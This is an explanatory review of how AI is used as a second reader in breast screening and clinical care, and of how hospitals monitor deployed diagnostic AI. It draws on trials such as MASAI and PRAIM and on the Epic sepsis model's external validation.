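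A few trials have studied real patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classification method could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying. But physicians who write their own notes may still adopt a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot, and the trial did not test this by giving them deliberately wrong advice.

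The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions in primary care but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Many primary care patients recover whatever the doctor decides, so a better decision may make no measurable difference to most of them. Higher scores on vignettes are even less direct evidence of a benefit to patients than better decisions in real care.

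## Second readings in screening programmes and clinics

Breast screening provides the best evidence on what a second reading achieves in ordinary care. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Since 2021, three large studies in Sweden and Germany, with more than 600,000 women in total, have added an AI to this routine.

### Two readers, a discussion and a recall

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe how double reading works at a hospital in Stockholm:

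1. The hospital takes two X-ray views of each breast.
2. Two radiologists read the images separately and call them normal or abnormal. Neither sees the other's answer.
3. If both call the images normal, the woman receives an all-clear.
4. If at least one calls them abnormal, two radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall her. They need not be the two who read it first.
5. A recalled woman has more imaging and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy. A pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

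At least one of the two radiologists flagged 4,104 of the 55,581 women. After consensus discussion, 1,629 women were recalled, 386 had a biopsy, and 250 had cancer. About 60% of the flags were therefore dismissed at the discussion stage, before the women heard of them.

Some screening programmes use arbitration, in which a further reader settles disagreements. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, so the second reading is not strictly a second opinion. In a meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for roughly 2,300 extra readings.

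The Stockholm routine resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, except that radiologists also discuss cases that both readers flagged. Cases skip discussion only when both readers call them normal. If both readers miss a cancer, it may come to light as an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. Lång and colleagues report that 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. The others may have been invisible or hard to see at the time. The interval cancer rate is therefore the closest a screening programme has to a count of shared misses, although it also includes cancers that no reader could have found.

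According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German breast screening programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading.

### Replacing the second radiologist

Dembrower and colleagues' study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested whether an AI could take the second radiologist's place. Two radiologists read every mammogram as usual, and a commercial AI read it in the background. Nobody saw the AI's answer at this stage. If any of the three flagged the images, the case went to a consensus discussion. Because the researchers had recorded all three answers, they could work out what would have happened with other combinations of readers:

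| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and the AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women sent to discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Recalled without cancer | 1,379 | 1,295 | 615 | 1,447 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (261 versus 250), with 4% fewer recalls and half as many initial readings. The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, and the second radiologist flagged eight that neither the first radiologist nor the AI had flagged. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI therefore added 19 detections and lost eight.

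Most of the AI's extra flags were false alarms, so the result depended on the discussions. The AI flagged 1,898 women whom neither radiologist had flagged. The radiologists recalled 87 of them, or less than 5%, and 19 (22%) of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged, and 15% of those recalled had cancer. The higher share of cancers among women recalled after a flag from the AI alone suggests that the radiologists demanded more evidence before acting on such flags. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists were inclined to dismiss these flags because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious.

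Some of the 1,811 women whose flags they dismissed may therefore have had cancer. Only women with a suspicious result had further tests, so it isn't yet known how many of the dismissed women had cancer or how many cancers all three readers missed. Dembrower and colleagues plan to look for these cancers in a later follow-up.

The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists and would have cut recalls by 47%. Radiologists would still discuss the images it flagged, but no doctor would look at the other 94%. If a woman whose images were not flagged later developed cancer, nobody at the hospital could say why the AI had classified her mammogram as normal. Dembrower and colleagues accept that using the AI alone raises questions about medical responsibility and whether the public would agree to it.

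### Sorting mammograms by risk

The MASAI trial in southern Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening in which an AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more.

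Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, add the final results on interval cancers, which were the trial's main outcome:

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
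| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the true effect could range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided before the trial to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result meets their standard for "no worse" but doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

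The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards (the rates correspond to about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other). Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, yet about 65 more were found in the AI group. Ordinary screening would probably have found some of these at a later round. Finding them earlier may be a real benefit, since most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Others might never have harmed the woman. Both kinds raise sensitivity, and chance may account for part of the difference.

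The radiologists saw the AI's score from the start. Hernström and colleagues hoped this would create a "beneficial bias", making the radiologists more alert to high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. The bias is harmful when the score is wrong, because a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who has reason to expect a normal image.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests how often this could happen. The older version of the software, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had a single reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but the figure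 for interval cancers was almost unchanged at 44.5%.

The radiologists were told to recall women whom the AI placed in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they did not simply follow the AI. AI-supported screening may be worse than double reading at finding invasive lobular cancers. It found 31, against 40 with double reading, although it found more of most other types. The difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the AI showed no sign of scoring lobular cancers too low. But a fault of this kind could go unnoticed within an overall gain of 29% unless someone counts the cancer types separately.

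### A second look after a "normal" reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use viewing software with AI support. The software labelled more than half of the examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. Its "safety net" appeared only after a radiologist had called an image normal that the AI rated highly suspicious. It then displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

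Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net had these results:

| | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called them normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her answer | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that may be too strong, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them independently. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had labelled normal. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

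After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group (37.4 versus 38.3 per 1,000). More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue, and some of these would never have become dangerous. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, which would help show how many of the additional findings mattered.

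The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function. This put more of the likely cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the AI's label and for which pair of radiologists had read the images, and several checks gave similar results. MASAI is still stronger evidence because it assigned participants at random.

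The "normal" label is more likely than the safety net to influence the radiologist's first judgement, because she sees the label before she opens the images. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the label and 30 seconds on those with neither the label nor an alert. Normal images may be quicker to read, but the label may also have made radiologists less careful.

In South Korea, one radiologist reads each mammogram, rather than two. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study conducted there. With AI support, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls did not change significantly. The review combines this result with those of MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, but advises against using the combined figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

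### When the AI reads first

An AI that helps in one arrangement can do harm in another. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), an AI or one of five radiologists read mammograms first. Four other radiologists then read the same images, with the first reader's findings marked by boxes, and made the final decision. The 220 women in the sample had 95 cancers between them. Each second reader saw about half of the cases after the AI and half after a radiologist, in random order.

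| First reader | Accuracy of first reader alone | Accuracy after second reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% |

The second readers corrected many of the AI's mistakes, but not enough to match the radiologists. Sossavi and colleagues had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, so it found about as many cancers but raised far more false alarms. A stricter threshold might have changed the result.

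Second readers treated an AI first reader differently from a radiologist. They were more likely to correct a mistake if the AI had made it. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a radiologist had. Knowing whether the first reader was an AI seemed to help. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew, and in 13.6% when they didn't.

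The second readers were much worse at finding cancers that the first reader had overlooked. The first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader also missed it in 32 of them. When the first reader had marked the cancer, the second missed it in only 13 of 316 readings. As in the Singapore mammogram study, the missed cancers may have been harder to see, or the lack of a mark may have reassured the second reader.

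These second readers would have behaved differently in a real programme. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that, at the cancer rate found in screening, AI-first reading would lead to 208 recalls per 1,000 women and human-first reading to 168. MASAI's radiologists recalled about 20 per 1,000. In the Sossavi study, a high proportion of the cases were cancers, the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and there was no consensus discussion to remove false alarms. The comparison between AI-first and human-first reading is more informative than either accuracy figure.

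### Marks and scores as partial explanations

It would be easy to conclude from ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI and PRAIM that an AI doesn't need to explain itself as long as a radiologist works alongside it. But none of these systems gave a bare yes or no throughout:

| Study | What radiologists saw | When they saw it |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | A score for the examination, outlines of suspicious areas and a score for each | In the consensus discussion |
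| MASAI | A score for the examination | From the start |
| MASAI | Marks on suspicious areas, with a score for each | At the end of their own reading |
| PRAIM | A "normal" label | Before reading |
| PRAIM | An alert with the suspicious area marked | After calling a suspicious image normal |
| Sossavi and colleagues | Boxes around suspicious areas | During the second reading |

Like a heat map, a mark shows only a location, but it may help considerably in catching errors. In all 19 cancers that only the AI flagged in ScreenTrustCAD, the outlined area matched the place where the biopsy found cancer. Without the outlines, the radiologists in the discussion would have had to search the whole image for something two colleagues had missed, and they might have dismissed more of the 19.

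None of the studies compared a second reading with an explanation. MASAI's comparison group had two radiologists and no AI, so the trial can't show whether the marks, the scores or the sorting produced the gain. These results show that accuracy can improve when the AI gives no reasons, but not that reasons are unnecessary. To test that, a programme could randomly assign radiologists to see the AI's score alone, the score with marks, or the score with a fuller explanation, and give another group a second human reader instead.

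Doctors in screening programmes also have unusually little need for the AI's reasons. A recalled woman has more imaging and perhaps a biopsy before anyone treats her, so her doctor can base the treatment on the pathologist's findings and explain it without mentioning the AI. A doctor who follows an AI's advice on a drug dose has no biopsy result to justify the decision. A woman wrongly given the all-clear is also less protected, because no further test follows.

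### Second readings outside screening

In most clinics, doctors can use an AI or ignore it, and nobody arranges a second reading. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* reports on 959 injured patients whose radiologists had optional AI support. The AI alone was right in 94.1% of cases and the radiologists with AI support in 93.4%. The AI found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the AI missed.

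Those figures imply that no fracture was missed by both the radiologists and the AI. Of the 567 fractures, the published sensitivities imply that the radiologists missed 57 and the AI missed 37. The figures also imply that they shared no false alarms. If their errors were independent, we would expect about five shared mistakes, and more if radiologists sometimes followed the AI. There were none probably because the reference standard counted an answer as correct whenever the two agreed. If so, the study could not have detected a shared error.

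In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) tested AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool, built on an OpenAI language model, checks the clinician's notes during the visit and warns her if it finds a possible error. Like PRAIM's safety net, it responds to a decision the clinician has already begun to make. Its warnings describe the concern in words, so she can compare it with what she knows about the patient.

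The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated visits from the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. But the tool also prompted clinicians to complete their notes, and a fuller record can make the same care look better to a rater. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI helped run the study, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

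The University of Birmingham reported a similar outcome in the later primary care trial. Neither result shows whether the written reasons mattered. A version of the tool that displayed only a red light would make a useful comparison.

### Choosing which cases need a second opinion

Reading every case twice is expensive, and most second readings change nothing, so researchers have looked for ways to pick the cases where a second opinion is most likely to help.

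A hospital could use a model to predict which images doctors are most likely to disagree about, and send those to a second doctor. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on medical images that several doctors had graded, to estimate how much doctors would differ on a new one. This predicted disagreement better than training a model to make the diagnosis and using its uncertainty as the estimate. But if every doctor overlooks the same thin rim of blood on a scan, the model will predict agreement, and the scan will not get a second reader.

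Another approach, learned deferral, decides case by case whether to use the AI's answer or a clinician's. The method looks at past patients with similar AI scores and chooses whichever reader made fewer errors. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 old scans with known results:

| AI's score for a bleed | Scans | AI wrong | Radiologist wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 7 | 21 | AI |
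| Middle | 200 | 60 | 30 | Radiologist |
| High | 100 | 8 | 14 | AI |

The AI alone would make 75 errors and the radiologist alone 65. Dividing the scans between them would leave 45. The radiologist would read only 200 scans, but nobody would catch the 15 errors that the AI makes when its score is low or high.

CoDoC, a system from Google's researchers, works on this principle. It needs only the AI's scores, the clinicians' answers and the true results for past patients, so it can work with a black box. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, tested it on past mammograms from a British screening programme. Compared with double reading and arbitration, it cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. These were simulations, so they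 don't show how radiologists would perform if they saw only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

A hospital can also choose who gives the second opinion. *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) describes two methods meant to find the expert most likely to disagree with the AI. The simpler one trains a separate model to imitate each doctor. If the AI predicts yes, the hospital asks the doctor whose model gives the lowest probability of yes, and if the AI predicts no, it asks the one whose model gives the highest. The other method trains a single model on all the doctors' answers. It calculates how that model's prediction would shift if one doctor's past answers counted slightly more, and picks the doctor whose answers would move it furthest away from the AI's prediction.

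De-Arteaga and colleagues tested both methods on 98 cases in which six physicians had judged the quality of images of the cervix. In 64% of the cases where the physicians had not all agreed, the first method found one who disagreed with the AI. The second did so in 72%. But a doctor who disagrees isn't necessarily right. If one radiologist flags far more scans than her colleagues, the method may send her many of the scans the AI has cleared, and she will raise more false alarms along with any bleeds she finds. They have not tested whether their method improves decisions.

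The ScreenTrustMRI trial gathers new evidence, whereas the methods above all provide another opinion on the same evidence. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how an AI scored the mammograms of women whose screening result was negative. The 6.9% with the highest scores could join the trial, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to have an MRI or not. An MRI can reveal a cancer that neither a radiologist nor an AI could see on the mammogram. The trial's main outcome is the number of advanced breast cancers over 27 months, so it will test whether the extra scan helps patients, not only whether it finds more disease.

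## Monitoring outcomes after deployment

PRAIM's radiologists rejected some of the AI's alerts. To learn how many of those alerts were for real cancers, the screening programme has to follow the women and compare the alerts with their later diagnoses. Outcome monitoring makes this comparison routine. It doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works, so it fits the view that proven accuracy matters more than explanation.

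### The monitoring loop

A hospital could monitor its head-scan system in six steps:

1. Log every output, along with the software version, the scanner, and the patient's age and sex.
2. Find out what each patient had, for instance from repeat scans and the course of the illness.
3. Calculate error rates, both overall and for separate groups of patients.
4. Compare them with a limit chosen in advance.
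5. Investigate if an error rate crosses the limit.
6. Depending on the cause, pause the system, repair it, or test and install a new version.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, treat the fourth step as a statistical test. If M₀ is the system's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance since then, and τ the largest fall the hospital will accept, the hospital should raise the alarm when it has strong evidence that

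M₀ − M₁ > τ.

Choosing τ is a medical decision because it sets how many extra missed bleeds the hospital will tolerate. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting a warning threshold and a stop threshold, and temporarily suspending the AI when safety is at risk.

The third step matters because an average can hide a serious decline in a small group. Suppose 90 of 100 patients with a bleed are scanned on an old scanner and 10 on a new one. If sensitivity stays at 90% on the old scanner but falls to 50% on the new one, overall sensitivity falls only to 86%.

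A new version can also introduce new faults. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report, describes AEGIS, a set of rules from the Karolinska Institutet for deciding whether to install a new version. The possible decisions are to approve it, approve it with conditions, refer it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm covers the version already in use.

### How many patients it takes

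Suppose the head-scan system's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one, the number of diseased patients it needs is about

(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)².

This gives 86 patients with a bleed. If 1% of patients have one, the hospital has to establish what about 8,600 patients had. Smaller falls take far longer to detect:

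| Fall in sensitivity | Diseased patients needed | All patients, if 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 24 | 2,400 |
| 90% to 80% | 86 | 8,600 |
| 90% to 85% | 316 | 31,600 |

A hospital that scans 200 heads a week would need 43 weeks to collect 8,600 patients. By then the system would have missed about 17 of the 86 bleeds, compared with about nine at its old sensitivity. To detect the same fall in sensitivity in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, the hospital would need to scan 86,000 patients, which would take more than eight years.

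The formula also assumes that the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly. If the hospital has to estimate the old sensitivity from an earlier sample of the same size, it needs about 199 diseased patients before the change and 199 after.

A fall in specificity is much easier to detect because healthy patients are common. About 87 patients would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. The hospital could therefore learn within days that the system was raising more false alarms, but could take most of a year to learn that it was missing more bleeds.

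Checking many groups also produces false alarms. A hospital that tests 20 groups at the 5% level should expect one per round even when nothing has changed. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that limit these alarms, and methods for choosing which patients to verify so that the hospital can verify fewer.

### Missed bleeds that nobody looks for

The calculation assumes that the hospital checks the diagnosis of every patient, including those the AI cleared, which it usually does not. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a bleed and the AI's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. If only flagged patients have further tests, the hospital will find 80 bleeds and none of the 20 that the AI missed. Its records will show a sensitivity of 100%, as they did before the decline. The number of bleeds it finds will drop from 90 to 80, but that could also happen if fewer patients had one.

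This distortion, called partial verification, is worst when no doctor sees the cases an AI clears. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals could then no longer use discrepancy audits, a traditional check on the quality of radiologists' reports. The paper suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal. According to the paper, staff reports of harm probably won't be enough, because staff rarely report incidents involving medical devices.

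A random sample of cleared scans helps, but it has to be large. If the AI has 90% specificity, it clears 8,930 of the 10,000 patients, including 20 who have a bleed. If radiologists recheck a random tenth of the cleared scans, the sample will contain two of the missed bleeds on average, with a 12% chance of containing none. Radiologists may make the same mistakes as the AI, so repeat scans or longer follow-up would be a better reference standard, but they cost more.

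### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Outcomes can also mislead when the AI predicts something that doctors can prevent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients would deteriorate without treatment. An AI flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations:

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
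| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The AI predicts as well as before, but it looks much worse in the records because 40 correct warnings now count as false alarms. A hospital that had set a minimum sensitivity of 70% would suspend a system that was protecting its patients.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect in simulations. When the share of patients who received treatment rose by 16 percentage points, apparent sensitivity was about 40% below its true value, and apparent positive predictive value was about 65% below.

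Alerts used in hospitals may have prevented enough deaths to affect measures of their accuracy. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* describes 11 US hospitals that introduced automatic alerts for patients at high risk of deterioration. The death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, though other changes at the same time may have contributed. Anyone who judged the alerts by how many high-risk patients died would conclude that the predictions had become less accurate.

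A hospital could avoid the distortion by withholding the alerts from randomly chosen patients and measuring accuracy in that group. Once the alerts are part of normal care, however, this could put those patients at risk. Ansari and colleagues would instead estimate how many events the alerts prevented and add them back. In the example, the corrected positive predictive value is

40/200 + 40/200 = 40%.

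Nobody can observe the 40 prevented events, so the hospital has to estimate them by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones. It cannot prove that it has accounted for every relevant difference between the two groups. Ansari and colleagues have tested the correction only in simulations.

### Results that arrive late

Some outcomes take months or years to appear. If a breast screening programme screens 1,000 women a week and waits two years to count interval cancers, it will screen about 104,000 women before the results for its first week are complete. If the AI began to miss more cancers on the first day, the programme would have used the faulty system to screen all of those women.

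*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning. If an AI predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, the hospital can check how well it predicts survival to day five. The hospital gets results sooner, but the AI might keep predicting early deaths well while getting worse at predicting deaths in the third or fourth week.

### The Epic sepsis model

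The best-known failure of a deployed prediction system involves sepsis. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, sold a model that calculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan:

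| | Hospitalisations |
|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Model raised an alert and patient had sepsis | 843 |
| Patient had sepsis but model raised no alert | 1,709 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

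The Epic Sepsis Model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference largely to how sepsis was identified and dated. Epic had identified it from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard if it predicts what doctors are about to do anyway. The Michigan team excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of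 sepsis that was less useful to hospitals and patients.

Some global explainability could have helped doctors notice the problem earlier. The model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, and a doctor who knew this could have suspected that some alerts would come after treatment had begun. People can often interpret regression models like this one, so it was probably a black box mainly because Epic kept the details private.

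Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alert threshold set to find 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

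The score needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A Michigan hospital that copied Emory's threshold would have missed more than 40% of its cases. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* argues that accuracy is a property of an AI and a hospital together, and likens local testing to the tables hospitals keep of which antibiotics work against their own bacteria.

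The new study's results are also distorted. It counted sepsis only if the patient had received antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so it left out cases that nobody treated. An alert could also have prompted a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct and the model look better than it is. A model looks worse than it is when its alerts help prevent the outcome, because those alerts then look wrong. Wong and colleagues (2026) found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which is some evidence against a large effect. They also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model makes no reliable prediction for them. In Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model gave a timely warning in at most about 42% of all cases there.

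By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study found that it performed poorly.

### Faults that monitoring detected at the Mayo Clinic

In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe routine monitoring that did lead to action. Their team at the Mayo Clinic runs 17 imaging algorithms, which process more than 10,000 sets of images a week. A weekly email lists how often each algorithm ran, and for two of them the number fell to zero.

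The first algorithm maps nerve fibres in the brain. MRI technologists had renamed a series of images, so the software that sends images to the algorithm no longer recognised the series. Support staff ran the algorithm manually until the team updated the software. The second algorithm outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning. A change to the hospital's technical systems had stopped images from reaching it, and the team retired it because another model was already available.

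Nobody needed patient outcomes or an explanation of a neural network to solve either problem. But in both cases an algorithm had failed to run, which is much easier to detect than a loss of accuracy. If the prostate algorithm had kept running but drawn its outlines a centimetre too far to the left, the weekly count would have looked normal. To find errors of that kind, the Mayo team relies on staff to report them and, for three algorithms, on outlines that specialists have corrected by hand.

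### When agreement stands in for the truth

Because outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, some researchers monitor an AI by comparing its answers with those of other AIs. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes an "ensembled monitoring model" for systems that detect bleeding in the brain. Five neural networks analyse each scan separately, and the radiologist should have more confidence in the hospital AI's answer when more of them agree with it. The method works with a commercial black box because it needs only the AI's answer and the scan.

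Fang and colleagues tested it with a commercial AI on 2,919 head scans:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five monitors agreed with the AI | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one monitor disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The AI was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one monitor disagreed, but on only 8.5% of those where all five agreed. A radiologist could therefore use disagreement to decide which scans to check more carefully. This would give her a warning about the patient in front of her, which outcome monitoring cannot do.

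The weakness is the 138 unanimous errors. Fang and colleagues also count positive and negative cases separately, and these counts match the number of patients with a bleed only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the AI's answers. On that reading, the AI missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds in this sample, and all five monitors also missed 117 of those 532.

The five monitors missed the same bleeds far more often than independent monitors would. All five found 632 of the 783 bleeds that the AI found, so each monitor found at least 81%. If each missed no more than 19% of the bleeds that the AI missed, and their errors were independent, all five would miss fewer than one in 3,000 of those bleeds. In fact, all five missed 22% of them. Most of the unanimous errors involved tiny bleeds or healthy scans with features that looked like blood, which suggests that the scans were hard for every network.

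The networks may also have learned from the same scans. Fang and colleagues trained the monitors on a public collection and don't know whether the commercial AI's developer used it too. They warn that unanimous errors could give clinicians false confidence. If 5% of patients had a bleed, the study's figures imply that one in 46 of the AI's all-clears would be wrong, compared with one in 114 of the unanimous ones. The monitors would make an all-clear safer, but far less so than independent monitors would.

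Fang and colleagues suggest a hospital could also track agreement over time, since a sudden change might mean the AI had become less accurate. This fails if the monitors get worse in the same way. Suppose a new scanner hides thin rims of blood, so the AI misses 20 bleeds in 100 instead of 10, and the monitors miss the same 20. The monitors still agree with the AI on every scan, so tracking agreement would not reveal the decline. Agreement can also fall because the monitors have got worse while the AI has not. To distinguish these cases, the hospital needs a reference standard for at least a sample of its patients.

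When the second reader is a doctor, Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat their paired-error audit on samples from ordinary practice, because an AI can become more accurate overall while more of its remaining errors coincide with the clinicians'.

### What hospitals and regulators do now

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a monitoring plan. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, based on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* adds that many institutions have no sustainable way to monitor AI systems, and recommends that each system have an owner and rules for when to stop using it.

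The FDA has called for more monitoring after deployment. Its guidance on medical software emphasises continued evaluation in real use, and in January 2025 it issued draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime. Developers can also agree with the agency on a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out future updates and how the developer will test them. According to *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, such a plan can mean that developers don't have to submit a new application for every version.

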